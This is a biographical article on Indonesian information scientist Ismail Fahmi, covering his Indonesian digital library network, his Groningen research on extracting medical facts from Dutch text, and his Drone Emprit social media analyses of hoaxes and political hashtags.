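# Ismail Fahmi, founder of Drone Emprit and Media Kernels Indonesia

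## Career in outline and the digital library network built in Bandung

Ismail Fahmi is an Indonesian information scientist who founded PT Media Kernels Indonesia. The company's software, also called Media Kernels, collects and analyses news and social media posts, and he publishes analyses made with it under the name Drone Emprit. He also teaches at Universitas Islam Indonesia in Yogyakarta. His first large project was at the Bandung Institute of Technology (ITB), where around 2000 he designed a program for storing theses and research reports in digital form and then led an effort to link the libraries that used it.

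Fahmi graduated in electrical engineering from ITB in 1997, according to the author's note in his 2001 conference paper, *The Indonesian Digital Library Network is born to struggle*. By 2001 he was a researcher in ITB's Computer Network Research Group and the founder and head of its Knowledge Management Research Group (KMRG), which built the library software. In a footnote to *Inovasi Jaringan Perpustakaan Digital Network of Networks (NeONs)* (2003), he described himself as KMRG's former head and a master's student in computational linguistics at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, on a programme due to end that December. His master's thesis, *Examining learning algorithms for text classification in digital libraries*, is dated 2004. His doctoral thesis, *Automatic term and relation extraction for medical question answering system*, is dated 2009 in the university's research database.

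Fahmi also worked outside the university. *Relation Extraction for Open and Closed Domain Question Answering*, a chapter he wrote with Bouma and Mur, gives his affiliation as Gresnews Media in Amsterdam. The chapter cites work from 2009, so the job probably overlapped with the end of his doctorate or came after it.

The subject of the master's degree is less certain than its date. *Ismail Fahmi*, a speaker biography from the 2023 French economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques, lists both Groningen degrees as information science. For the master's, the biography is the only source for that description, which differs from Fahmi's own footnote. The two labels may well refer to the same programme, since *Using Multilingual Terms for Biomedical Term Extraction*, by Fahmi, Bouma and van der Plas, gives Information Science as their address at the university. The biography doesn't date any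 of the three degrees, and the year of the ITB degree comes from Fahmi himself, not a university register.

### Theses nobody could reach

Before the network existed, an Indonesian researcher who wanted a thesis from another university had to track it down by hand and wait for a photocopy in the post. Academic libraries had no reliable inter-library loan system, according to *Indonesian Digital Library Network*, a profile of the project from about 2002. Much of the universities' output was "grey literature", meaning reports and theses that no publisher issues.

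Putting the documents online would not by itself have solved this, because few Indonesians used the internet. In 2001 Fahmi cited an estimate by the Indonesian internet providers' association of about 2 million users that year, in a country of 210 million. The association later raised its 2001 figure to 4.2 million. Most providers operated around Jakarta. Few universities and research institutes had a permanent connection, and most had a dial-up modem or nothing. A student in Irian Jaya (now Indonesian Papua) would have had trouble even sending a query to a server in Bandung.

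The work began in 1999 as a catalogue of ITB's own research that people could search on campus. Fahmi designed the first two versions of the program for that purpose. It was called Ganesha Digital Library (GDL), after the Hindu god who is ITB's symbol. When the team decided to connect other libraries, the old code was no longer suitable. According to the project profile, Fahmi turned down a scholarship for a master's degree in Japan and rewrote the program in two months of 16-hour days. He was the project's principal investigator. *Pembangunan Jaringan Digital Library Nasional di Indonesia* (Fahmi, 2001) lists two donors: Canada's International Development Research Centre, from November 2000 to March 2002, and YLTI, an Indonesian foundation for telecommunications research, until July 2001.

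### How a record travelled

Fahmi considered two established ways to combine separate collections. A data warehouse copies everything to a central site, where users search it. Mediation leaves the data in place and passes each user's query to the libraries that hold them. Both require the user to have a good connection while searching. Fahmi chose instead to copy the catalogue to the users, a design he called "mirroring unified metadata". Metadata describe a document in a structured form, such as by title, author and date, and a library can share them without sharing the document itself.

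A library could join with as little as one personal computer and a modem. It installed GDL, which ran on Windows or Unix with free supporting software, and registered with the network's secretariat to get a serial number and an identifier. The identifier for ITB's central library was JBPTITBPP, in which JB stood for West Java, PT for a higher education institution, ITB for the university and PP for its central library. Each record a library shared included its identifier, so that readers elsewhere could trace the source.

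Staff then uploaded documents and described each one in Dublin Core, an international metadata standard with 15 basic elements. Fahmi gives the example of a lecture on religious tolerance that the scholar Alwi Shihab delivered at ITB's Salman Mosque in 1997. The digitised recording took up more than 7 megabytes, far too much to send to dozens of servers over telephone lines. The network only had to send the recording's metadata record, a short text containing the title, speaker, keywords, abstract, date and a pointer to the audio file.

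From time to time the library's server contacted a central server, the hub, and identified itself with its code and serial number. It sent the hub its new records and could delete old ones. Then it downloaded all or some of the other partners' records. People on campus could then search the holdings of the whole network on their local server, even when the telephone line was down. To read a document, they had to fetch the file from the library that held it or order it by e-mail. A library without a permanent connection could also copy its files to the hub, so that readers could get them while the library was offline. It cut large files into fragments, which the hub reassembled.

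Fahmi planned two routes for this exchange. An administrator would start transfers by hand over the web whenever a connection was available, and Unix servers would make them automatically by e-mail. The web route worked, and in 2001 the University of Muhammadiyah Malang, in East Java, used it to send its metadata to the hub in Bandung. The e-mail route was still unfinished when Fahmi wrote the *Outcome Report of National Networked Digital Library, Indonesia*, which covers the year to November 2001.

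The design has a drawback that follows from Fahmi's own comparison. Mediation guarantees that users see current data, whereas a mirrored catalogue is only as current as its last synchronisation. A library that seldom dialled in would therefore have offered its readers an outdated catalogue. That seems a reasonable trade-off for theses, which do not change once the examiners have passed them.

### Posting instead of harvesting

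While Fahmi was designing the network, academics elsewhere were working on the same problem in the Open Archives Initiative (OAI). Its protocol divides servers into data providers, which hold documents and their metadata, and service providers, which collect ("harvest") the metadata and offer it to users. Because the service provider initiates each harvest, the data provider has to be online at a public address whenever one begins. A library on a dial-up line or behind an internet café's shared connection cannot meet that condition.

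Fahmi's answer was to have the library start the connection. In the 2003 paper he set out a Protocol for Metadata Posting with six commands. Two open and close a session, two send records singly or in batches, and two send a file in pieces and tell the hub to join them. Once a library has posted its records, the always-online hub can answer harvesters on its behalf. The protocol leaves the OAI's own requests unchanged, so a server with a permanent connection can still work in the OAI manner. According to Fahmi, the OAI did not add its own posting mechanism until late 2002, in an extended version of its protocol.

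The network had posting before it supported the OAI protocol, although Fahmi presented posting as an addition to that protocol. The 2001 paper already describes commands for sending records to the hub and fetching them back, and does not mention the OAI. The November 2001 report still lists support for the OAI protocol among the plans for the following months. The OAI's vocabulary, adopted later, made the network compatible with libraries abroad.

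The 2003 paper also contains a plan to split the network into clusters, each with its own hub, for groups such as the state Islamic institutes or the kindergartens of Bandung. The central hub would keep the directory of servers, and each community would look after its own members. Fahmi hoped this would spread the burden of technical support, which until then had fallen on Bandung.

Fahmi called GDL open source in the report to the donors, but the team did not put the code on a public server. People who wanted the program had to fill in an application form and sign a promise to share, through the network, whatever they managed with it. Ordinary open-source licences do not require this. The team may not have applied this rule strictly. In the 2001 conference paper, Fahmi wrote that anybody could download and install GDL and that only partners had to register, and he repeated this in *Perkembangan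 dan Tantangan Masa Depan The Indonesian Digital Library Network* (2002). By then, people had downloaded GDL more than 1,500 times, but just over 30 partners were sharing anything. If all those users did sign, the promise led very few of them to share.

### Results against the plan

The Indonesian Digital Library Network, or IndonesiaDLN, began with a meeting in the hill town of Lembang, near Bandung. KMRG ITB's *Hasil Pertemuan IndonesiaDLN di Lembang, 3-4 Oktober 2000* (2000) records its results. Forty representatives of 23 research and education institutions attended. They adopted Dublin Core as the basis of a common metadata standard and elected Fahmi as the network's first secretary-general. The launch followed at a seminar in June 2001. (The abstract of the 2003 paper has October 2001, but the reports written at the time agree on June.)

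In the November 2001 report Fahmi compared the outcome with the original proposal:

| | Planned | Reported, November 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner servers | 7 | 25 connected; more than 60 institutions and individuals registered |
| Collection | At least 5% of the theses from one ITB graduation period, and 5% of ITB's research reports, in full text | About 3,500 titles across all partners |
| Standards | Metadata, classification, and procedures for submitting documents | Metadata only; the team judged the others impractical |
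| Organisation | A central agency at ITB, with branches at the partners | An open forum with an office at KMRG |

The server count is the strongest result. At the end of July 2001, 14 institutions had connected, and by November the total was 25. Between September and November, KMRG staff installed GDL at 11 state Islamic institutes in a project with McGill University of Canada. These institutes probably account for most of the growth in those months, since their number matches the increase. A ministry and a foreign university chose the software, which shows real demand, but the 25 libraries did not all find GDL and set it up unaided.

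The proposal set a target for the collection as a share of ITB's own output, but the report gives the total for the whole network. Fahmi wrote that the target needed revising now that so many other partners had joined. The total also somewhat overstates the network's digital collection. In April 2002, when the hub held some 4,200 records, 1,273 were entries from an ordinary book catalogue, with no digital document behind them. Fahmi conceded that they did not belong there. The largest contributor of metadata at that point was the energy services company PT Elnusa, with 1,355 records and 7 files. ITB's central library had 1,226 records and 1,071 files.

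The design allowed libraries without a permanent connection to join the network, but they contributed little at first. Of the 76 partners registered in April 2002, 40 had only a temporary connection, although the 76 include three test entries and the network's own two hubs. In the 2001 paper, Fahmi tabulated the records each partner had shared by the end of July and concluded that the type of connection was no barrier to sharing. His figures support a weaker claim. The six partners on dial-up had supplied 107 of 1,386 records, or about 8 per cent, and half of those came from Fahmi's own notebook computer, which he had registered as a personal library. ITB's central library alone had supplied 720. Of the 3,028 registered users, 2,610 had signed up at ITB. These figures come from the network's second month, so they don't show how far it could have grown, but a modem and a free program were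 clearly not enough to fill a digital library.

One shortfall Fahmi listed for the donors was that librarians, not students, had submitted most of the material. He thought every institution would need a policy to change this habit. Undergraduates made up about 42 per cent of users in mid-2001, but undergraduate work accounted for only 80 of the roughly 1,400 items. Fahmi attributed this to a belief that such work was not worth publishing, which he did not share.

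The other admitted shortfall was that participants at the June 2001 workshop would not agree to form an association or consortium. In November Fahmi told the donors that this had not yet been achieved. By the following April he was describing the loose forum as a deliberate choice, meant to keep formalities from hindering sharing. Partners paid no fee and had only a moral duty to contribute. His argument is fair enough for a network in its first year, but the arrangement left no body with its own money or staff to run the hub once the grants ended.

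The 2001 paper brought early recognition from abroad, winning first prize in an international paper contest of the American Society for Information Science and Technology, which held its annual meeting in Washington that November. The jury judged a paper written when the network had 14 institutions, so the prize is better evidence for the quality of the idea than for its results. On the Washington trip, Fahmi also presented the network at the World Bank, and KMRG agreed to work with an international network of thesis libraries based at Virginia Tech.

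### What remained

The network kept growing after the Canadian grant ended in March 2002, though more slowly. By October 2003 more than 90 partners had registered and more than 40 were actively sending metadata. *Development of Indonesia's National Digital Library Network* (Fahmi, 2005) put the membership at 45 two years after the launch. In the publisher's abstract of the chapter, Fahmi credited the network's success to the posting protocol, the open-source software and the plan for community clusters. The membership figures best support the role of the protocol, since so many partners lacked a permanent line. The clusters were still largely a plan in 2003.

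By then Fahmi was in Groningen. For his master's thesis, he used IndonesiaDLN records that people had already sorted into subject categories to test how well three machine learning methods could learn to do the sorting. The methods were those of computational linguistics, and he stayed in that field for his doctorate.

The National Library launched a separate network project with the provincial and regional libraries in 2010, according to *Indonesian National Digital Library*. Surachman (2011) treated IndonesiaDLN as one of five Indonesian networks that librarians could learn from. It is unclear whether any libraries still exchange records through the hub in Bandung.

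The software lasted longer at ITB, where it was developed. ITB's *Pemanfaatan Digital Library* (2016) reports that the institute's repository still ran on GDL in 2016. A study by Diah Ayu Merdekawati, Ninis Agustini and Edwin Rizal, summarised in Unpad's *Ganesha Digital Library* (2025), found it in use there almost a decade later. (Unpad, or Padjadjaran University, dates the program to 2000, which fits GDL's third version but not its first.) The shortage of student submissions has ended, because a rector's decree now requires students and staff to deposit digital copies of their work. Access to full texts, however, has become more restricted. In 2001 anyone who registered could download them from a GDL server. The 2025 study found that people outside ITB could read only the abstracts and had to go to the library in Bandung for the full text of a thesis.

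## Doctoral research in Groningen on extracting facts from text

IndonesiaDLN moved descriptions of documents between libraries. In Groningen, Fahmi turned to extracting facts by computer from the text of the documents. The university's record dates Fahmi's doctoral thesis to 2009, but Kizito, Fahmi and colleagues, in *Computational Linguistics and History of Science*, date it to October 2008, which may be the date of the manuscript. Nerbonne (2008), in *Computational Linguistics could Serve History of Science*, slides for a talk that April, listed Fahmi as a candidate due to finish around the end of the year, with Gosse Bouma as main supervisor.

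The aim was to let a computer answer medical questions in Dutch. Groningen's program for this was Joost, which did the question answering in IMIX, a national research framework. Tjong Kim Sang, Bouma and de Rijke describe IMIX as aimed at focused access to documents. In *Question Answering for Dutch using Dependency Relations*, Bouma, Mur and colleagues explain that Joost could either search for promising paragraphs once a question came in or look the answer up in a table of facts that the group had extracted beforehand.

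Where tables existed, they gave better answers than paragraphs did. On questions from a European evaluation contest between 2003 and 2005, Bouma and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank of 0.74 to 0.88 for answers from tables and 0.53 to 0.62 for answers from paragraphs. This measure is an average over all questions, where each question scores 1 if the first answer is right, a half if the first right answer is the second, a third if it is the third, and so on. The table method suited medicine because most medical questions ask about definitions, causes, symptoms or treatments. Fahmi's thesis is about filling such tables automatically.

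As was typical at the time, each stage of the system used its own rules or small statistical model, and the whole system relied on a grammar program, a thesaurus and hand-annotated texts. A much later thesis from Delft, *Generating and Evaluating an Automated Dutch Clinical QA Benchmark*, instead prompts a general-purpose language model to write clinical questions and answers from Dutch medical guidelines.

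### Telling definitions from other sentences

About 15 per cent of the project's medical test questions asked for a definition, such as what a runner's knee is. Reference works usually give definitions in sentences of the form "X is Y", but sentences that define nothing can also have this form, such as "RSI is a major problem in the Netherlands". In an earlier trial on a mixture of encyclopedias and web pages, only 18 per cent of the sentences with this form were definitions.

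Fahmi and Bouma (2006), in *Learning to Identify Definitions using Syntactic Features*, trained classifiers to separate the two kinds. They extracted "X is Y" sentences from the medical pages of Dutch Wikipedia and judged 2,500 by hand. Of the 2,299 clear cases, 1,366 were definitions. Simply accepting the first sentence of each article and rejecting the rest gave the right answer 75.9 per cent of the time. The best classifier reached 92.2 per cent. It used the words, pairs of adjacent words, the sentence's position in the article and some grammar, for example whether the subject had an article in front of it. ("Paracetamol is a painkiller" has none, whereas half of the non-definitions had a subject with a definite article.)

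Grammar contributed little of that gain. Using only words and position, the same classifier scored 90.7 per cent, and naive Bayes, a simpler method, scored 90.3. Fahmi and Bouma expected position to be a weaker clue in texts less orderly than Wikipedia, so the classifier would probably score below 92.2 per cent on ordinary web pages.

### Recognising terms and grouping their variants

For his thesis, Fahmi used two Dutch medical reference works: an encyclopedia for general readers and the Merck Manual, a handbook for professionals. Together they contain almost 1.2 million words. The first stage of the pipeline was term extraction, which finds the words and phrases that name things in a field.

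Kizito and colleagues compared two filters for this. One accepted certain sequences of word classes, such as an adjective followed by a noun, and the other accepted every noun phrase identified by Alpino, Groningen's parser for Dutch. The word-class filter had higher precision (37 per cent of its candidates were real terms, against 20 per cent) and higher recall (it found 62 per cent of the real terms, against 38 per cent). Nerbonne called the result surprising, given the quality of the parser. One weakness of the noun-phrase filter was that the parser ignored commas and brackets, so a disease and the synonyms listed after it could merge into one long candidate.

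Fahmi then ranked the candidates. He scored two-word phrases by how strongly their words were associated, since the words in a real term such as "body mass" should occur together more often than by chance. The two best statistics gave an average precision of 88 per cent over the first 500 candidates, compared with 67 per cent for a plain frequency count. Single words can't be scored this way, so Fahmi used how often they appeared inside highly ranked longer terms, which raised precision only from 54 to 56 per cent. The top three single words were "doctor", "year" and "woman".

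The second stage grouped different names for the same thing. Fahmi gave the program three pairs of synonyms, including "retina" and its Dutch equivalent "netvlies". The program searched the corpus for these pairs, noted the wording around them, such as "X (or Y)", and used that wording to find new pairs. It checked the new pairs against web pages, discarded the weak ones and repeated the search with the rest. A strict check, which required the two words to appear on the web in set phrases, found 233 pairs with 98 per cent precision, though it wrongly accepted "lens" and "cataract" as synonyms. A loose check, which only required the words to appear together, found 699 pairs with 61 per cent precision.

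### Labelling Dutch terms through English

At this point the program had a list of terms, but they were not yet classified as diseases, treatments and so on. The third stage gave each term one of the 135 classes in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large medical thesaurus. Only 5 per cent of the 3.1 million terms in Fahmi's index of the UMLS were Dutch, and the rest were English, so he translated the Dutch terms on the list with Google's translation service and looked for them among the English ones as well.

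Suppose the Dutch text contains "aangeboren afwijking", which is not in the index. The translation is "congenital anomaly". The search software reduces English words to their stems, so this matches "congenital anomalies", a term that the UMLS took from a classification for primary care. The Dutch phrase then receives that entry's label, "Congenital Abnormality". The translation only has to be good enough to find the right class, which is easier than finding the exact term an English-speaking doctor would use.

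The program tried five kinds of match in order and stopped at the first that gave a result. Fahmi tested the method on the 2,000 most frequent terms in a corpus that annotators at Tilburg University had already labelled by hand:

| Step | What had to match | Share of terms labelled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root form of the Dutch term | 33.8% | 83.7% |
| 2 | Exact Dutch wording | 15.6% | 88.7% |
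| 3 | English translation of the whole term | 32.9% | 65.4% |
| 4 | Main noun of the Dutch term | 10.3% | 78.6% |
| 5 | Any one word of the translation | 7.4% | 20.3% |
| All | | 100% | 73.3% |

Step 3 used translation to label about a third of the terms, none of which had an exact match in Dutch. This reduced accuracy somewhat, but roughly 430 of the labels were correct.

The last step needed extra rules because it returned so many entries. For "infectious enterovirus", the index produced 5,542 entries containing at least one of the two words. The program kept those of the first 100 that had the same number of words as the query. It then counted their classes and found 28 viruses, 12 diseases and 3 proteins or related substances. It passed on up to three classes because the correct one was sometimes second or third, but the test counted only the first.

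The UMLS method also missed most phrases of time, such as "during the pregnancy", finding only 11 of the 48 in the test. Fahmi added a list of patterns for them after looking at the terms the program had missed. This made the test score slightly too high, but by at most about two percentage points, because the patterns could add only 37 of the 2,000 terms.

The program made some of the errors itself, such as labelling "arts", the Dutch word for doctor, as a medical procedure. Others came from converting the 135 UMLS classes into the 11 that the annotators had used. The annotators had marked angina pectoris as a disease, while the program labelled it a symptom. Fahmi thought the program was right, but counted the answer as wrong. Precision was about 80 per cent for diseases and symptoms, but about 35 per cent for features of diseases or persons. Many of the disease features were adjectives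 such as "deadly", which have no main noun to match.

Canisius, van den Bosch and Daelemans reported the only earlier result on the same corpus, 68.9 per cent, in 2006. They trained a classifier on the corpus itself, without a thesaurus. Fahmi's 73.3 per cent suggests that the thesaurus helped, but his test contained only frequent terms, which may be easier. In their later chapter, Bouma and colleagues report 78.2 per cent for the 1,000 most frequent terms, which also suggests that frequent terms are easier.

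### Connecting the labelled terms

The fourth stage was relation extraction, which finds how two terms are connected, for example that a virus causes a disease. In Dutch, the parts of "wordt veroorzaakt door" ("is caused by") can stand side by side or at opposite ends of a clause, so a pattern of neighbouring words misses many cases. The program instead recorded the grammatical path between two terms in Alpino's analysis. This path runs from the subject to the verb and then to the noun after "door", and it stays the same when the word order changes.

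A path such as "X leads to Y" can express several relations, or none of medical interest. Fahmi gave each path a weight for each relation:

weight = (P in sentences with the relation ÷ P in the whole medical corpus) × frequency

Here P is the probability of finding the path, and the frequency is its count in the sentences with the relation. The ratio is higher for paths that are typical of the relation, and the frequency prevents a path that occurs once or twice from ranking high by chance. The program then attached the labels from the third stage to both ends of each path. For example, a path might count as a cause only when it linked a virus to a disease.

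The labels made a large difference to accuracy in a test on the medical pages of Dutch Wikipedia. When both labels fitted the pattern, the program extracted 7,170 facts, of which about 91 per cent were correct. When only one fitted, it extracted 14,892, about 60 per cent of them correct, and when neither did, it extracted about 5,100, 41 per cent of them correct. One error in the last group was the statement that a spark causes a fire, which is true but not medical. These estimates are based on 20 checked examples for each relation in each of the three groups. Bouma and colleagues give 83 per cent for the first group because they weight the seven relations equally. The 91 per cent figure gives more weight to definitions, which were numerous and easy to extract.

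The program also missed many facts, finding 67 per cent of the causes but only 24 per cent of the diagnoses in test sentences from the annotated corpus. The test excluded sentences such as "The disease is caused by a surplus of growth hormone", where the disease's name is in an earlier sentence. These were difficult for the program, so recall on running text would have been even lower.

### What Joost gained

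Fahmi, Bouma and Mur put the extracted facts into Joost and asked it 58 medical questions. They compared three versions: one that only searched paragraphs, one with tables from hand-written patterns and one with tables from the learned patterns. The chapter's percentages correspond to these numbers of correct first answers:

| Question type | Questions | Paragraph search | Hand-written patterns | Learned patterns |
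|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 25 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Cause | 22 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| Symptom | 11 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 58 | 10 | 20 | 31 |

The learned patterns also had a higher mean reciprocal rank than the hand-written ones, 0.605 compared with 0.420. (The chapter gives the improvements as 42 per cent in rank and 52 per cent in first answers, but its scores give 44 and 55.) The gain is clear, but the test was small and used only questions that had an answer in the corpus. Patients would also have asked questions that had none.

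The same chapter includes an experiment outside medicine, closer to Mur's research than to Fahmi's. Starting from ten pairs of footballers and their clubs, the program built a table from newspaper articles in which only about 1 per cent of the entries were correct. Joost still answered 41 of 66 football questions correctly, because each question supplied the player's name and so Joost never retrieved most of the wrong entries. With a stricter filter, 26 per cent of the table was correct, but it had just 196 entries and Joost answered only 11 questions correctly.

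### Library records again, and Gresnews

Fahmi also continued his work with libraries. He worked with Junte Zhang, Henk Ellermann and Bouma on Semantic Web for History (SWHi), a project to make the university library's catalogue data on early American printing easier to search. *SWHi System Description* (Fahmi, Zhang and colleagues, 2007), presented at a conference in Innsbruck, describes the system. *Mapping Metadata for SWHi* (Zhang, Fahmi and colleagues) explains how the team converted the data.

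They began with 36,305 records of works printed between 1639 and 1800. A program split each record into its parts and linked them in an ontology, a formal scheme of classes and relations. The ontology contained about a million statements and took some of its relations from Dublin Core, the standard IndonesiaDLN had used. A historian could use the system to check whether George Washington had published about events of his own lifetime, which it did by combining dates, authors and subjects. His publications in the collection were mostly about the Revolutionary War.

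Some of the links were rough guesses. Zhang and colleagues assumed that authors knew the people they wrote about, which would wrongly link a biographer to a king who had died centuries earlier as an acquaintance. They don't report how often this assumption was wrong.

The chapter on Joost by Bouma and colleagues was published in 2011, according to its bibliographic record, and lists Fahmi's affiliation as Gresnews Media. It does not give his job title or describe his work there, so the affiliation is not evidence that he was already applying these methods to news.

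## Media Kernels and Drone Emprit: origins, method and business

After working with medical reference texts, Fahmi turned to news and social media. Analysts use Media Kernels to find out who is discussing a subject, in what tone and with whom. Published accounts agree that he began it around the end of his doctorate but differ on its origins.

### Amsterdam, around 2009

Legowo (2023), in *Ketika Penyebaran Berita Palsu Melahirkan Industri Baru*, dates the system to 2009 and writes that it was developed in Amsterdam at Media Kernels Netherlands B.V. and first used in Indonesia in 2012. Legowo takes these dates from a 2019 article on the website Good News From Indonesia. According to OODA Loop's *In Indonesia, Fake News is Ubiquitous* (2019), a short digest of a VICE profile, Fahmi finished the software while completing his doctorate and later adapted it to all social media platforms.

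Both accounts could be right, since he finished the thesis at about that time, but they imply different beginnings, one as a doctoral student's side project and the other as a company's product. He can't have reused much of the medical program to analyze Indonesian posts, because it depended on a Dutch parser and a medical thesaurus. His experience training classifiers would have been more useful.

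Neither Legowo nor OODA Loop gives a founding year for PT Media Kernels Indonesia. The system's arrival in 2012 doesn't show that the company existed by then, since a Dutch company could have served Indonesian customers.

The name Drone Emprit combines "drone", as in the flying camera, with "emprit", the Javanese word for a small finch-like bird. It was in use by April 2018, when *Political parties, candidates turn to big data to win big* (Dewi and Sulaiman, 2018) described Drone Emprit as one of several Indonesian "big data" consultancies. The name has since overlapped with Media Kernels. Legowo lists "Media Kernels or Drone Emprit" as a single product, sold alongside FactMiner and TopicMap, and the biography from Les Rencontres Économiques also treats them as one system.

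OODA Loop credits Fahmi with an important part in a crackdown on fake news after the 2014 presidential election, but doesn't explain what he did. He became known through two cases in 2016. One concerned a false report of deaths at a mass demonstration in Jakarta. In the other, a ministry asked him to trace a claim about millions of Chinese workers. Software that collects social media posts can show which accounts published a claim early and which ones spread it, but finding out whether a demonstrator died or how many foreigners work in the country takes hospital or immigration records.

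According to OODA Loop, by the end of 2019 Fahmi was the first expert news outlets turned to when an issue dominated social media, such as the unrest over racial discrimination in West Papua.

### From keywords to a map

An analysis begins with a choice of keywords and dates. In April 2022, for example, Fahmi examined the hashtag #TurunkanJokowi ("bring down Jokowi") from 3 to 8 April. This choice limits the results, because a search for a hashtag also finds people who used it to object to it, and misses people who discussed the same subject in other words.

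The software then collects the matching posts. Legowo lists the data for an earlier analysis of the same hashtag, in 2019: each tweet's date, retweets and likes, and the user's name, profile picture and number of followers. Dewi and Sulaiman write that Indonesian consultancies typically gather public posts from Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, and articles from news sites. A count of posts over time shows when discussion of a subject began to rise sharply.

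In 2018, Drone Emprit measured public sentiment mainly by popularity, which is roughly the amount of talk about a person, and favourability, which is how positive that talk is. Fahmi told Dewi and Sulaiman that popularity does not always reflect favourability. For example, a minister in a scandal may have the highest popularity of any politician in the country.

Sentiment analysis measures favourability by sorting posts into positive, negative and neutral. An employee of Sazbuzz, a competitor, described a simple method in which a program searches for a keyword such as "president", finds the words people most often use with it, and divides those words into positive and negative. Sazbuzz had compiled word lists for Indonesian, local languages and slang. Such lists fail on sarcastic posts like "Wonderful, another flood", a complaint that contains a positive word. Sazbuzz was then still developing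 a tool to read text in images, such as the screenshots and memes that Indonesians often post.

Drone Emprit also assigns emotions to posts, such as fear. Legowo attributes Drone Emprit's analysis to artificial intelligence and natural language processing, but doesn't describe the classifier or give an error rate for either kind of label. A reader therefore can't tell whether a difference of a few percentage points between two politicians is real or due to labelling errors.

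The next step is the social network analysis (SNA) map, which shows accounts as points and their retweets or mentions as lines. In the following invented example, ten accounts are tweeting about a rise in bus fares, and a line joins two accounts if one has retweeted the other.

| Account (invented) | Owner | Has retweeted | Number of accounts that retweeted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Student union | – | 5 |
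| B | Student | A | 1 |
| C | Student | A, B | 0 |
| D | Student | A | 0 |
| E | Student | A | 0 |
| F | Anonymous | – | 4 |
| G | Anonymous | F | 2 |
| H | Anonymous | F, G | 0 |
| I | Anonymous | F, G | 0 |
| J | Local reporter | A, F | 0 |

Mapping software usually draws accounts close together when many lines connect them. Here A to E would form one cluster and F to I another, with J between them. A and F would stand out as the most retweeted accounts.

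The map doesn't explain the clusters, so an analyst now has to read the posts. Suppose A's cluster wants lower fares and F's cluster wants the mayor to resign. The analyst could reasonably conclude that the students in this sample were not spreading the call for resignation. Concluding that somebody had organised F's cluster to exploit the students' protest would be much riskier, because the map would look the same whether F, G, H and I were four angry passengers or one person with four accounts. J's position in the middle is also ambiguous, because a reporter may retweet both sides without supporting either.

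A few prolific accounts can also distort a count of posts. Suppose the four anonymous accounts each write six posts against the mayor, while the other six accounts write one post each, none of them hostile. Then 80 per cent of the posts (24 of 30) are negative, but they come from 40 per cent of the accounts. Neither percentage measures what the town's passengers think, since most of them have posted nothing.

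The same gap exists on a national scale. Dewi and Sulaiman put the number of Indonesian internet users at 132 million in 2018, about half the population. The other half could not appear in the data, and many who were online never posted about politics. Legowo adds that private channels such as WhatsApp and Telegram are hard for fact-checkers to reach, so a rumour may circulate widely before anyone mentions it in public.

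Fahmi told Dewi and Sulaiman that the method and opinion polls complement each other, with social media data providing the up-to-the-minute picture that polls lack. In the same article, Yose Rizal, the director of the monitoring company PoliticaWave, made a stronger claim, saying that the candidate with the most positive sentiment online had won more than 90 per cent of the time in Indonesia. The article doesn't list the elections behind that figure. Fahmi's position is easier to defend because the data leaves some people out.

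### What detection achieved in the 2019 election

Insani (2020), in the Universitas Gadjah Mada master's thesis *Pemanfaatan Drone Emprit untuk Penguatan Ketahanan Siber dalam Pemetaan Hoaks*, examined the problem that finding the source of a hoax does not stop it. The thesis used data stored in Drone Emprit, interviews and direct observation to study hoaxes on Twitter during the 2019 presidential campaign. One was a rumour about seven shipping containers full of pre-marked ballot papers, and another was the activist Ratna Sarumpaet's invented story that she had been beaten up.

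Insani compared Drone Emprit's work with a cybersecurity framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which divides the handling of a threat into identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. Drone Emprit contributed to identification and detection. The benefit depended on how quickly the people responsible for a hoax and the authorities cleared it up. Insani also concluded that the system could separate "voice" from "noise" and so help avoid social conflict. A study of hoaxes in one campaign can't establish this much broader claim, because nobody knows how much conflict there would have been without the analyses.

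### Two analyses of #TurunkanJokowi

In a qualitative study of how the public received Fahmi's work, Legowo examined hand-selected tweets, mainly from two threads in which Fahmi analysed the same hashtag three years apart, and the replies to them.

In September 2019 students were planning a protest under the hashtag #GejayanMemanggil ("Gejayan calls", after a street in Yogyakarta). #TurunkanJokowi began to trend a day after the students' hashtag. In a thread on 24 September, Fahmi wrote that people had asked Drone Emprit who created #TurunkanJokowi, and he compared the patterns of the two hashtags. The accounts pushing #TurunkanJokowi were outside the student campaign's network, and student accounts had neither written nor amplified it. He warned that demands other than the students' own might also appear in speeches at the protest. The news outlets Tempo and Detik quoted the thread.

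People had asked who created the hashtag, but Fahmi showed only who was not spreading it. Legowo later searched Twitter for its first appearance and found a tweet from 1 March 2018 replying to a complaint about the government. That was about a year and a half before the protest, which supports Fahmi's view that the hashtag did not originate with the student campaign, though it doesn't rule out that some protesters agreed with it.

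In spring 2022 the hashtag returned before a student demonstration planned for 11 April. Fahmi again used Drone Emprit and concluded that the people behind the increase were probably trying to exploit the demonstration. He found that the dominant emotion was fear, with tweets making the protest sound so terrible that Jakarta would have to close down. He advised students to watch for others hijacking their message. Many tweets, however, combined #TurunkanJokowi with #MahasiswaBergerak ("students on the move"), which could have been the work of outsiders attaching themselves to the protest or of students who wanted the president to go.

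The public response had changed by then. In 2019 the thread received 18,200 retweets and 376 replies. Many users thanked Fahmi or warned each other about provocateurs, although one called it too early to analyse anything and told people not to trust such work. In 2022 there were 3,152 retweets and 434 replies, and Legowo found that the replies tended to oppose his conclusions. The counts fit that description, since replies rose from about 2 per 100 retweets to about 14. (Legowo also gives 7,632 quote tweets for 2022. These are probably likes, since the far more widely shared 2019 thread had only 1,350 quote tweets.)

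In a 2022 reply, one critic wrote that to be fair, Fahmi should also investigate who was supporting a third term for the president, a postponement of the election, or a pro-Jokowi hashtag. Twenty other users liked the reply. The complaint was about his choice of subject, so even a correct analysis of #TurunkanJokowi would not have answered it.

In December 2021 a user made a cruder attack, asking where Drone Emprit got its data, accusing Fahmi of feeding in whatever he liked, and saying that anybody could buy the product. Fahmi responded with a video of a talk explaining the concept and the technology. In September 2021 some supporters of politicians praised Drone Emprit's "digital electability" figures as very accurate and added the name of Puan Maharani, the speaker of parliament, to their tweets. Legowo thought that using the figures this way could make Fahmi look partisan to her opponents.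 Legowo also attributed some of the suspicion to Fahmi's habit of simplifying his results for Twitter.

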